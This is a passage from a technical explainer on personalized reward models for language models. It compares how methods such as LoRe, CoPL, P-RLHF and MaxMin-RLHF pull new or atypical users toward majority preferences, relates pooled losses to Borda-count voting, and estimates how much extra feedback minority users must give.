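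Bose and colleagues found that LoRe's average accuracy on new users rose steadily as those users supplied more choices. LoRe therefore responds to a person's own data, although the average can rise while some users are stuck at the edge of the shape. Lee and colleagues, however, tested LoRe on the same kind of simulated users and found it slightly less accurate than one reward model for everyone.

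### CoPL: an average of similar users

In *CoPL*, a neural network takes a graph linking existing users to the responses they chose or rejected and produces a vector for each user and each response. A user's score for a response is the dot product of their vectors.

When Ben arrives, the system collects his neighbors, the existing users who chose a response that he also chose. For each neighbor, it computes the probability of each of Ben's choices under that neighbor's scores and adds up the logarithms. It then converts these totals into weights that sum to one, giving better matches more weight. Ben's vector is the weighted average of his neighbors' vectors.

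The weights sum to one even if every neighbor is a poor match. Suppose Ben has picked the short answer in all eight of his pairs and has only two neighbors, Dev and Eve. Each once chose the same short answer as Ben, but both usually prefer detail. Dev's scores give each of Ben's choices a probability of 40%, and Eve's give each 30%. The total log probabilities are 8 × ln 0.4 = −7.3 for Dev and 8 × ln 0.3 = −9.6 for Eve. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weights favor the better match. At a temperature of 1, Dev gets 91% of the weight and Eve 9%. Ben's averaged vector then gives the short answer a 39% chance in the next pair of this kind, even though he has always picked it.

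Eight more choices like these raise Dev's weight to 99% and the prediction to 40%, where it stays. Extra data make it clearer that Dev is the better match, but they can't move Ben beyond Dev. The prediction would improve if a later choice linked Ben to a closer neighbor, or if developers retrained the graph with Ben in it, which would give him a vector of his own. (CoPL's final reward model uses the vector to select a specialized component of a language model, so its scores need not be exact averages. The vector is still all the information it has about Ben.)

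Averaging works well when close neighbors exist. For new simulated users of four types with 16 choices each, the weighted average predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, compared with 59.9% for a plain average of the neighbors and 59.2% for a vector fitted to the new user's own choices. With short records, borrowing from other users was more accurate than relying on the user's own data, as expected from shrinkage theory. But the 100 test users came in equal numbers from the same four types as the 10,000 training users, so they probably all had close matches, and the experiment is weak evidence about someone like Ben.

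### P-RLHF: a generic user alongside the real ones

Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF), from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), learns a vector for each user, called a user embedding, and adds it to the model's input. Every choice then counts twice in training, once under the user's own identifier u and once under an identifier u₀ that is the same for everyone, as if one generic user had made all the choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* gives the loss for a reward model as

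loss = −E[α · log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x, u) + (1 − α) · log P(chosen preferred to rejected | x, u₀)]

The original version trains a language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, but the same two-part structure works with any preference objective.

The mixing weight α runs from 0, where the user embeddings get no training and the model learns one set of preferences from everyone's pooled choices, to 1, where the generic term disappears. Lowering α doesn't necessarily pull Ben closer to the majority. The generic term doesn't contain his embedding, so it can affect him only through the parameters he shares with other users. How much it affects him depends on how far his embedding can change his scores.

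Suppose the score difference between the detailed and the short answer is a shared number s plus a personal shift. With three users like Ana for every one like Ben, the generic term fits best at s = 0.85. If the shifts can take any value, Ana's can be +1.35 and Ben's −3.05, which gives them their true differences of +2.2 and −2.2. So the two terms don't conflict, and with enough data and training, α doesn't affect the result.

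Now suppose an embedding can shift the difference by at most 1. With α = 1, the best shared value is 0.46, and the model predicts that Ben picks the detailed answer 37% of the time. With α = 0.5, the shared value rises to 0.68 and the prediction to 42%, and as α approaches 0 the prediction approaches 46%. Lowering α makes the prediction for Ben less accurate, but most of the error comes from the limit on the shift, since even with α = 1 the prediction is 27 points above his true rate of 10%.

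Even with unlimited shifts, Ben's embedding has to move further from the shared value than Ana's. This matters while his record is short or if the developer stops training early. A user with no record has no trained embedding. An obvious substitute is the generic identifier, which predicts the pooled preferences of everyone in the data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* found this embedding method the most accurate of those it compared on all three datasets, but classed it as unable to adapt to new users.

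### A pull that fades and a limit that stays

A fading pull moves Ben's estimate toward other users by an amount that shrinks to zero as his choices accumulate. A permanent limit restricts which estimates the system can produce, so even with endless data he gets only the closest one available. For a shared basis with unrestricted weights, the expected squared error is roughly

w²v + (1 − w)²d² + g²

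where g is the gap between Ben's true preferences and the closest ones that the basis can express, and d is the distance from those closest ones to the shrinkage target. As Ben makes more choices, v goes to 0 and w goes to 1, so the first two terms vanish. The gap g stays the same until developers change the basis.

| Method | What can fade as the user makes more choices | What stays until developers retrain the shared part |
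|---|---|---|
| VPL | The penalty's pull toward the center, if the fit term is a sum or β falls | Collapse, and any taste that the networks never learned to represent |
| LoRe | Only the influence of the starting weights | Confinement to mixtures of the basis functions |
| CoPL | The weight on worse-matching neighbors | Confinement to averages of neighbors |
| P-RLHF | The head start of pooled preferences | Any limit on how far an embedding can shift the scores |

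The pull toward the population prior may persist in practice even when it should fade. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's latent vectors and accuracy changed little as new users supplied more examples. VPL's encoder is fixed after training, and an encoder trained on eight choices at a time may make poor use of eighty.

Capping the pull or using a heavy-tailed prior reduces only the part that fades. In LoRe, for example, even the best fit to Ben's own data is confined to the basis. To close the remaining gap, developers have to change what users share, by adding basis functions or retraining with people like Ben in the data. Each added function adds a weight to estimate from the same fifteen or so choices, which raises v. A system that can express more tastes therefore needs more data from each user to find the right one.

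Fifteen choices are too few to show whether the pull toward majority preferences fades or permanently limits accuracy for a single person. With a longer record, a developer could plot prediction accuracy against the number of choices supplied. Accuracy that is still rising suggests a fading pull, while accuracy that levels off well below the person's own consistency suggests a permanent limit.

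## Whether a pooled loss is a hidden vote among users

The basis functions, encoders and priors that users share usually come out of one training run on everyone's choices. The objective of that run is a pooled loss, which adds up prediction errors over all users' data:

L = Σᵤ Σᵢ ℓ(choice i of user u; θ, zᵤ)

Here θ is the set of shared parameters, such as the basis functions, and zᵤ is the set of user u's personal parameters, such as the weights on those functions. The error ℓ is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice. Barreto and colleagues minimize a loss of this kind. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) do too in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, where they fit a shared representation and a personal vector for each user at the same time.

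Ben's zᵤ appears only in his own terms of the loss, so other users influence it only through θ, which appears in everyone's terms. Training changes θ to lower the total loss, even when that raises Ben's part.

### What the pooled loss adds up

In the earlier example of three Anas and one Ben, each person's score difference combines a shared number s with a personal shift of at most 1. At s = 0 the model is equally wrong about everyone. Raising s to 0.46 increases Ben's average loss per choice by 0.10 and lowers each Ana's by 0.06. If all four have supplied the same number of choices, the Anas' combined reduction of 0.18 outweighs Ben's increase, so training raises s.

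The outcome also depends on how much data each user supplies, because every choice adds one term to the loss. The table shows the predicted chance of picking the detailed answer under three ways of weighting the same four people.

| Weighting | Shared value s | Each Ana (true rate 90%) | Ben (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice equally, with 50 from each Ana and 5 from Ben | 1.05 | 89% | 51% |
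| Every user equally | 0.46 | 81% | 37% |
| Every group equally | 0 | 73% | 27% |

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so, like Stein's criterion of total error, it permits a loss to one person whenever others gain more in total. The pooled loss is a strange kind of utilitarian sum, though, because it gives a user with fifty choices ten times the influence of a user with five, which few utilitarians would defend. It also adds up prediction errors rather than welfare, so it doesn't measure how much harm each error does.

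Minimizing this sum also differs from an election because it sets only the shared parameters θ, while an election decides the outcome for everyone. A personalized model can give Ana a long answer and Ben a short one, so their interests conflict only where θ can't serve both. If personal shifts were unlimited and there were enough data, the number of choices each user had supplied wouldn't matter.

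### One reward for everyone ranks by Borda count

When all users get the same scores, the comparison with voting is exact. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the Borda count of a response as the probability that a random user prefers it to another response, averaged over all the responses. They prove that if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly and the data are unlimited, a single reward fitted to all users ranks responses by Borda count. At the best fit, the sum of each response's predicted win rates equals the sum of its observed win rates, so a response with a higher observed total must have a higher score.

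Their proof that this can differ from ranking by average utility uses three responses:

| Response | Utility to users | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

(Each count includes a half for the response's comparison with itself.)

Response a has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. The fitted reward still ranks b first, because 90% of users prefer b to c. Without c in the data, a would rank first.

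Some dependence on other options is hard to avoid. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a rule for combining rankings must either let the choice between two options depend partly on others or give some person or small group special power. In reward modeling, however, the other options are whatever responses the developer sampled. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give an example with two types of user in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To see how common such reversals are, they estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

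They also show how the Borda count can favor a compromise that nobody wants much. In their example, three equally common types of user judge short, medium and long summaries. All three types value medium summaries at 1. One type values long summaries at 4, another values short ones at 4, and all other values are 0. Short and long summaries each have a higher average reward than medium ones, 1.33 against 1, but medium ones have the highest Borda count.

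No method can reliably recover average utility from anonymous choices. Siththaranjan's team compares two populations. In the first, half the users gain 3 from a response and half lose 1, so the response raises average utility. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it lowers average utility. If users simply pick whatever they like better, both populations split 50–50. Knowing which rater made each choice helps if people choose more consistently when they care more, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

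### What survives when the model knows the user

If each user supplies unlimited data and the model is flexible enough, the model's scores for Ben rank responses by his own preferences. The Borda result then applies only within one person. For example, Ben may want short answers at work and long ones in the evening. If the model doesn't know the time of day, his scores combine the two preferences by Borda count.

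In real systems, though, the model's only information about Ben is his record, so it gives the same scores to everyone with the same record. Whatever those users would still disagree about is hidden context. By the theorem, a sufficiently flexible model therefore ranks responses for Ben by a Borda count among users who have made the same choices as he has. A new user has made no choices, so this group is the whole population. If the encoder has collapsed, the group is the whole population for every user, however long their record is.

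Each choice a user makes changes which group of users the prediction reflects. With three users like Ana for every one like Ben, the model predicts that a new user picks the detailed answer 70% of the time. Among people who have picked the short answer once, three-quarters are like Ben, and the prediction is 30%. Among those who have picked it twice, 96% are like Ben, and the prediction is 13%, close to Ben's true rate of 10%. This is a best case because there are only two types of user and the model can represent both.

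### A best guess or a verdict

The idea that personalization still aggregates preferences is older than language models. In *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000) connected collaborative filtering to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. They found that collaborative filtering researchers often make assumptions similar to those conditions, and that only very restrictive methods are consistent with desirable properties of aggregation. *Trust-based recommendation systems* reaches a similar result for personalized recommendations, with five axioms that no system can satisfy together. On this view, personalization still counts other users' votes, but in a separate election for each user.

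*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that such theorems need adjustment before they apply to RLHF. A more basic objection is that using other people's data to make a prediction need not give them a vote. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk from other patients' records isn't letting those patients vote on the treatment. Sharma (2013), in *Symmetric Collaborative Filtering Using the Noisy Sensor Model*, builds a recommender on this idea, treating other people's ratings as noisy sensors of one user's rating and combining them with Bayes' theorem. Ana's choices then count only as far as they help to predict Ben's. If they predicted nothing, a well-fitted model would give them no weight, however many users shared them, whereas a vote would still count them.

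This is a good defense of the prior's starting guess, and it holds up fairly well with finite data. As long as Ben's record is short, he gets roughly what the majority wants, and if he leaves after five choices, he may never get anything else. But the guess is the most accurate on average for people with his record, and his next choice can correct it.

The defense fails for tastes that the basis can't express. Suppose there is room for one more basis function. A function for warmth would lower the loss of 900 users by 0.01 per choice, and a function for brevity would lower the loss of ten users by 0.5 per choice. If every user has supplied the same number of choices, the total gains have a ratio of 9 to 5, so minimizing the pooled loss produces the function for warmth. The ten users can't reverse this later, because the basis stays frozen while the system fits their weights. This is much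 closer to a vote than to a guess, because two groups compete for one function and the group with the larger total gain gets it. *PAFO* (2026) likewise expects a personalized reward model trained on everyone's data to learn mainly the majority's preference structure.

The guarantees that Park and colleagues prove for personalization rest on two assumptions that exclude this case. The shared representation must be able to express every user's true reward, and users' personal vectors must vary in every direction it covers. When both assumptions hold, pooling simply improves the estimate of each person's preferences. An atypical user may violate the first assumption, and the second nearly fails when only ten users differ from everyone else in some direction.

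*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tries to separate estimation from voting. It first fits a LoRe-style basis and personal weights for a pool of potential jurors, then adds a democratic stage. But if the basis can't express a juror's tastes, the juror's reward model misrepresents them in that stage, so the pooled loss affects the outcome before the vote. The paper's experiments allow negative weights, which should make such misrepresentation less common.

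### Whether anyone loses from personalization

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement" because it serves users with minority preferences much better and nobody else worse. The four users above fit this description. A single reward for everyone predicts that each picks the detailed answer 70% of the time. With a limited personal shift and equal weights, the predictions are 81% for each Ana and 37% for Ben, which is better for all four.

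With short records, the claim is too strong. In the one-number model of shrinkage, T is the variance of true preferences and v is the noise in a user's own estimate. A system that gives everyone the population mean has a squared error of d² for a user at distance d from the mean. Personalizing with the best data weight w gives an expected squared error of w²v + (1 − w)²d², which is worse whenever d² < Tv/(T + 2v). If v equals T and preferences follow a normal distribution, 44% of users are close enough to the mean for personalization to increase their error. For a user exactly at the mean, the expected error rises from 0 to a quarter of T, because the system now reacts to noise in that user's record. Personalization is still well worth having because it halves the average error across all users, but it helps people far from the mean and slightly increases the error for typical users.

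Barreto and colleagues similarly conclude from their error bound that if all users have the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between users can't fit the data any better than one that doesn't, and may need more data to reach the same accuracy. Gârbacea also cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models, but an average improvement doesn't rule out worse results for some users.

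### Weighting users or groups equally

Developers can remove the advantage of long records by dividing each user's loss by that user's number of choices. In the example with four users, this lowers the prediction for Ben from 51% to 37%, but the Anas still outnumber him. The division also makes the shared parameters noisier, because a user with five choices then counts as much as a user with fifty.

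*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives equal weight to groups of users in federated learning, where each user's data stay with that user and a server combines locally trained models. The server first averages the models within each group, weighted by amount of data, and then averages the group models equally. Each user's personalization starts from the resulting model, so the method changes the population prior itself. It can help an atypical user only if the grouping puts that user with similar people. Within a group, the members with the most data still have the most influence.

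Small groups may not always need extra weight. *P-GenRM* (2026) assigned samples from PRISM to groups of similar users, with 18 to 930 samples per group. Its accuracy was 65.2% with groups weighted equally and 65.3% with samples weighted equally, so small groups did about as well as large ones. Accuracy still ranged from 58% to 75% across groups, and a group's average can hide members who differ from the rest.

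### Max-min and small groups

A max-min objective maximizes the result for whoever does worst, rather than the total. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a separate reward model to each group's choices and then trains one language model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group, which seems to protect minorities well.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, AAAI 2026) found that the protection weakens as the minority's share of the data falls. They simulated two groups on two tasks. On IMDb film reviews, the majority wants concise reviews and the minority mainly wants positive ones. On school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, the majority mainly wants short solutions and the minority wants guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score under max-min with separate reward models and under the paper's method, which lets groups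 share features.

| Minority share of data | IMDb, separate | IMDb, shared | GSM8K, separate | GSM8K, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Max-min gives priority to the worst-off group but adds no information about what that group wants. The error bound for a separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from its group, so for a minority with 1% of the data, max-min prioritizes a poor estimate of its preferences. On IMDb, the minority's score fell steadily as its share of the data shrank. On GSM8K, the pattern was less regular, and the score was lowest at 5% rather than 1%.

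Sharing features is another way of borrowing from the majority. It raised the minority's score at every minority share of the data up to 10%, with the largest gain at 1% on IMDb and at 5% on GSM8K. On GSM8K it did slightly worse than separate models once that share reached 15%. Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound for their method that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, which seems optimistic for a small group. The corresponding bound from Park and colleagues has one part that shrinks with everyone's data and another that shrinks only with each user's own data, because a person's weights can't be learned from other people's choices.

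A max-min objective also requires a way to compare rewards between people. Suppose Ana values the detailed answer at 2.2 and the short one at 0, and Ben the reverse. The lower of the two rewards is 0 for either answer, so the answers tie. Adding 5 to both of Ben's rewards changes none of his predicted choices, but Ana's reward is now the lower one for both answers, so the detailed answer wins. Adding 5 to Ana's rewards instead makes the short answer win. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of users' rewards give a result that doesn't depend on such arbitrary constants. Mukherjee's team avoids the problem by assuming that rewards are linear in known features, which makes comparisons between groups well defined.

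Max-min over prediction errors doesn't depend on the constants, because they cancel in every comparison. In the example with Ana and Ben, it gives s = 0, the same as weighting groups equally. But a user who picks at random has an average log loss of at least 0.69 under any model, so a max-min objective could prioritize the least consistent user instead of the one whose tastes the model fits worst.

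### The cost of a true average

Shirali and colleagues take the average reward over user types as the natural target for a single model that serves everyone, though they regard how to aggregate rewards as a social and policy question. They ask whether developers can reach this target with direct alignment, which trains a language model on people's choices without a reward model. Anonymous choices are not enough, so they consider a richer dataset in which every type of user judges every pair of responses.

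One consistent method, meaning one that converges to the target as data accumulate, uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that everyone picks A divided by the probability that everyone picks B equals e raised to the sum of their reward differences, so unanimous choices are enough to compute the average. Treat the three Anas and Ben as four types. All four pick the detailed answer 7.29% of the time and the short one 0.09% of the time. The ratio is 81, its logarithm is about 4.4, and dividing by four gives the correct average of 1.1. Fitting one reward to their pooled choices gives 0.85 instead. However, the unanimous-pairs method discards the 93% of comparisons on which the four disagree.

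Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types of user, because any consistent loss of the kind they study must then discard every comparison on which types disagree. A developer using direct alignment therefore can't both use all the data and reach the true average. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, their consistent loss raised a language model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. The test didn't measure the effect of discarding data, because the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed.

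In practice, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the data with the result. Personalized reward models then become the input to an explicit aggregation. Shrinkage doesn't distort this average if every record is equally informative, because the pulls toward the mean cancel out. They don't cancel if minority users have shorter records. With a data weight of 0.8 for each Ana and 0.2 for Ben, the average of the shrunken estimates is about 1.6 instead of 1.1, so the aggregate favors the majority more than an average of the users' true preferences would.

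## How much more feedback an atypical user must give

An atypical user has to make enough choices to outweigh the starting guess, while a typical user gets good predictions without making any. Two small models show how much extra feedback this takes. Both assume the system can represent the user's tastes, because no amount of feedback helps someone whose tastes lie outside a fixed basis.

### Two types of user

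Suppose that 95% of users are like Ana and 5% are like Ben, and that both types are less consistent than before. Anas pick the detailed answer 75% of the time, and Bens pick the short one 75% of the time. The odds that a new user is a Ben are 1 to 19. By Bayes' theorem, each short pick multiplies those odds by 3 (0.75/0.25), and each detailed pick divides them by 3.

Ben picks the short answer three times in four, so each of his choices raises the log odds of his type by an average of half of ln 3, or 0.55. The model starts with odds of 19 to 1 against his type, so his log odds must rise by ln 19, or 2.94, to reach even odds. That takes 5.4 choices, so his average log odds first favor his type after the sixth choice. If only 1% of users are like Ben, the starting odds are 99 to 1 against his type, and this happens after the ninth choice. Ana needs no choices, because the model starts out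 95% or 99% sure of her type.

In general, if a share q of users belongs to the minority type and each choice matches the user's type with probability a, the number of choices needed is about

n = ln((1 − q)/q) / [(2a − 1) · ln(a/(1 − a))]

The table gives this number, rounded up.

| Share of users like Ben | Choices match type 60% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| 1% | 57 | 9 | 3 |
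| 0.1% | 86 | 13 | 4 |

The number of choices Ben must make grows only with the logarithm of his rarity. At 75% consistency, he must make about four more choices if he is ten times rarer. Consistency matters much more, since a drop from 75% to 60% means he must make nearly seven times as many choices. If individual preferences are as weak as they appear in the data from real raters, the 60% column may be the most realistic.

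Individual waits vary widely around these figures. At 95 to 5 and 75% consistency, Ben needs three more short picks than detailed ones to get past even odds. This takes six choices on average, but he has a 42% chance of getting there in his first three and a 3.5% chance of still waiting after fifteen. At 99 to 1 he needs a lead of five, which takes ten choices on average, and he has a 12% chance of still waiting after fifteen. The average of ten is slightly more than the formula gives because the lead must be a whole number.

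At even odds, the model still can't predict which answer Ben will pick, because it gives both the same probability. It takes about eleven choices for the model to become as sure of Ben's type as it was of Ana's before she made any. The prior does protect Ana, however. Her own inconsistent picks have a 1 in 27 chance of ever leading the model to favor the wrong type, compared with 1 in 3 if both types had started with equal odds.

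### A range of tastes

Most tastes probably vary by degree, so the second model uses the normal prior from the shrinkage formula, with mean m and variance T. Positive values mean a preference for detail. The mean is above zero, and the user's true value, −b, is below zero. Let s now stand for the noise variance of a single choice, so that a record of n choices has noise variance s/n. The expected estimate is then

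(m·s − b·n·T) / (n·T + s)

and it changes sign after

n = (s/T) · (m/b)

choices. Take m = 1, T = 1 and s = 4. (Four is the lowest noise variance that the Bradley-Terry formula allows for one choice, which carries at most a quarter of a unit of information about a score difference.) The expected estimate changes sign after 4 choices for a user at −1 and after 8 for a user at −0.5. Mild dissenters therefore wait longer than strong ones for the model to place them on the right side.

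When the expected estimate changes sign, half of these users still have estimates with the wrong sign. The table also shows how much feedback it takes for nine in ten to have estimates with the right sign, with and without the prior.

| True value | How often the user picks the short answer | Expected estimate changes sign | Nine in ten on the right side | The same, from the user's own data alone |
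|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 2 choices | 5 choices | 2 choices |
| −1 | 73% | 4 choices | 14 choices | 7 choices |
| −0.5 | 62% | 8 choices | 41 choices | 27 choices |

The last column separates two causes of the wait. A mild preference is hard to detect under any method, and the prior adds to the delay. For a user at −1, the prior doubles the number of choices needed, from 7 to 14. A user at +0.5, whose preference for detail is also mild, has no such wait. With the prior, the model places at least 92% of these users on the correct side, regardless of how many choices they have made.

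In this population, 16% of users prefer short answers, most of them only mildly. The median user in this group is at about −0.4 and needs about ten choices before the expected estimate changes sign. Users with a stronger preference for short answers are rarer and need fewer choices, because each choice gives more information, but their estimates are further off in the meantime. After four choices, the expected estimate is −0.5 for a user at −2, which is 1.5 too high, and +0.25 for a user at −0.5, which is 0.75 too high.

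### Cold-start experiments report averages

Researchers have tested how quickly reward models adapt to new users, but the designs mostly can't show the burden that these models predict.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* gave new simulated users from PersonalLLM 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. The best method was Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small network on many users to predict a person's next choice from a few examples. With 30 to 300 pairs, it came close to the accuracy of separate reward models trained on the full data. Giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than using one reward model for everyone.

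These results are averages over new users. The paper singles out one minority user, but that user comes from the training data. Even the paper's smallest budget, 30 pairs, is more than a typical PRISM participant supplied. In the two-type model with 75% consistency, it would be enough for nearly all users like Ben, even at 99 to 1. The simulated users also never contradict themselves, whereas the paper puts human consistency at probably no more than 90%. So by the first measurement, atypical users would already have given most of the extra feedback they need.

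GPO's success may also depend on how much users have in common. In PersonalLLM, only 16% of the pairs have at least 30% of users disagreeing with the majority. In P-SOUPS, another simulated dataset, 98% of the pairs have that much disagreement, and GPO failed to learn the preferences of even the users in its training data, no matter how many samples it had.

*CoPL* used amounts of feedback closer to those in real records, with eight choices from each new user when there were two types of user and sixteen when there were four. With the smaller of two language models, it beat a single reward model by about 1 percentage point for two types and 6 points for four. It performed about as well for new users as for users in the training data, and the paper concludes that eight choices are enough in practice.

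But its user types were equally common. With two types, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the first model predicts that no one must give extra feedback. With four, the odds against each type are only 3 to 1. A version with groups of 95% and 5% of users, and separate results for each, would directly measure how much more feedback the smaller group must give.

### Giving hard-to-learn users more weight

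Meta Reward Modeling, described in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), builds each user's reward from a few shared base functions, as LoRe does, but also learns the weights from which every user starts. Training simulates the arrival of a new user by adjusting the starting weights to fit a small part of one user's choices and testing the result on the rest. The system then updates the starting weights and the base functions so that the next adjustment works better. The population prior is therefore a point from which a few choices can move the estimate in useful directions, and it need not be the average user.

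A second component gives more influence to users whose choices the model still predicts badly after the adjustment. It ranks the users in each training batch by their remaining error and sets a threshold, normally at the median. The weight on a user's error rises smoothly as that error passes the threshold.

Cai and colleagues tested this on real raters from PRISM. They kept half of the users out of training and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. The table shows accuracy for the users kept out.

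| Version | All new users | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight for hard-to-learn users | 64.5% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Without learned starting weights | 63.1% | 41.9% | 36.1% |

The extra weight raised accuracy for the worst tenth by 0.7 percentage points. That gain is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between splits, though over 20 splits it is probably not pure chance. The learned starting point helped more, but neither change brought the worst tenth's accuracy close to 50%.

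The worst-served users in this table are those with the lowest measured accuracy, and they may not be atypical. Each had only about three conversations for testing. If every user had the same 65% chance of a correct prediction on each of ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 37% by luck alone. Cai and colleagues describe hard-to-learn users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback", and extra weight can help only those whose feedback is unique. When the researchers concentrated the weight on the hardest tenth of each batch, overall accuracy fell and the worst users did no better, as one would expect if many of the hardest users are inconsistent.

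It is also unclear how far a new user's weights move from the shared starting point. In training on PRISM, the adjustment is a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, so much of the gain may come from better shared functions rather than faster adaptation to each user.

### What the training users must supply

How fast a system can learn a new user's tastes also depends on who was in its training data. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) derives a precise condition for a model that learns shared features and each user's weights on them together, updating both after every choice.

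Kang measures success by regret, the difference in a user's true reward between the best response and the one the model ranks first, added up over all rounds. If users' weights span every direction in the feature space that could change which response is best for someone, a simple learner that always acts on its current best fit has bounded regret, so the total stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, any learner in a broad class has a worst-case regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

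Kang's condition is weaker than Park and colleagues' assumption that users vary in every direction, because it doesn't require variation in directions that never affect the best response. For example, if no user's top choice depends on emoji, the training users don't need to differ in their taste for emoji.

The condition depends on which tastes are present, not how common they are, so a few users like Ben can satisfy it. But learning may take longer when such users are rare. The limit on regret grows with 1/γ², where γ is the smallest increase in average prediction error caused by any mistake that would lead to wrong recommendations. If a mistake affects only the 1% of users who resemble Ben, averaging over all users makes γ a hundred times smaller, and 1/γ² 10,000 times larger, than in a population of Bens. This is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast, but it shows that bounded regret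 can still be very large.

Kang's simulation has ten users, who together make 400,000 choices. Most of the regret came early in all three runs, but the last wrong recommendation came after about 103,000, 225,000 and 380,000 choices. Even in the fastest run, that is about 10,000 choices per user.

The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of users who keep returning, so it doesn't cover a new user who makes fifteen choices. Kang compares the condition to results on transfer learning, in which the training tasks must span the directions that a later task needs. By that analogy, the system can adapt quickly to a new user who likes brevity only if the training users varied enough in their taste for brevity for it to learn that feature.

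### Choosing better questions

Some choices reveal much more about a user's tastes than others. The model from Lee and colleagues estimates a new user's tastes separately from each choice and gives more weight to the more precise estimates. A system can also select which questions to ask. In CoPL's data with two types of user, the accuracy figures imply that the types agree on about half of the pairs. Those pairs can't show which type a user belongs to, so asking only about the others would roughly halve the number of answers needed to identify the user's type.

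Poddar and colleagues test active questioning with VPL. The system draws candidate sets of questions from existing data, estimates how much the answers to each set would reduce its uncertainty about the user's latent vector, and asks the most informative set. In simulated control tasks, where an agent has to act on a user's preferences, this method reached the same performance with half as many questions. The researchers suggest it could transfer to language models, but this experiment didn't involve language.

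In their language experiments, they selected questions more simply, by removing pairs on which all simulated users agreed or had no preference. They compared this setup to a survey from which each user answers two to eight questions. Ordinary feedback would include many uninformative pairs, so a user would probably need to make more choices than these experiments suggest.

Active questioning reduces the feedback needed on average, but it may help Ben less than others. Suppose that half of the Anas like formal answers and half like casual ones, that Bens have no preference about formality, and that choices match a user's taste 75% of the time. If 5% of users are Bens, a question about formality gives about 0.18 bits of information about the user's type, and a question about length about 0.04. A strict information-gain rule would ask about formality until about three consistent answers had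 settled it, and only then about length. Poddar's team uses a formula that treats all possible answers as equally likely, which may favor questions with rare but revealing answers. A developer could also reserve one or two early questions for tastes that are rare but important to detect.

### Who leaves before the model has learned

These waits assume that the user stays. Suppose, for illustration, that the system shows each user its top-ranked response and that each disappointing response has a 10% chance of making the user quit. In the two-type model with 75% consistency, a system that still favors detail disappoints Ana a quarter of the time and Ben three-quarters of the time. After six rounds, 14% of users like Ana and 37% of users like Ben have quit. Users like Ben now make up 3.7% of the remaining users instead of 5%, so a prior estimated from those who stayed would give the next Ben's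 type a lower starting probability.

Under the same rule, mild dissenters in the second model are more likely to leave than strong ones. A user at −0.5 is disappointed less often than a user at −2 but waits four times as long for the expected estimate to change sign. About 40% of users at −0.5 would leave before it does, compared with 17% of those at −2. If people with strong preferences are also quicker to quit after a bad answer, strong dissenters could instead be more likely to leave.

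Common research datasets are badly suited to measuring this. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment were paid, so they had a reason to continue that ordinary users lack. Researchers then often remove people with short records. Cai and colleagues dropped PRISM users with fewer than six conversations. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, they dropped raters with fewer than 50 choices, which left 40. *When Personalization Meets Reality* used only the five most prolific raters from the same dataset. Such filters make methods easier to compare, but they exclude the people for whom the starting guess matters most. A deployed service could measure the effect by recording how often its first few responses go against each user's choices and checking whether users with more of these mismatches return less often.

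## Experiments with simulated minority users

Simulations can measure how accurate a model is for users who disagree with most others, but work on personalized reward models mostly reports averages, which hide the accuracy for these users. *PAFO* reports accuracy separately for minority and majority users on two datasets.

### Who counts as a minority

The paper measures how common a user's tastes are by their support rate, the share of other users who agree with that user's choices. For a user u with N pairs in a population of U users,

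Supp(u) = (times another user also prefers the response u chose) / (N · (U − 1))

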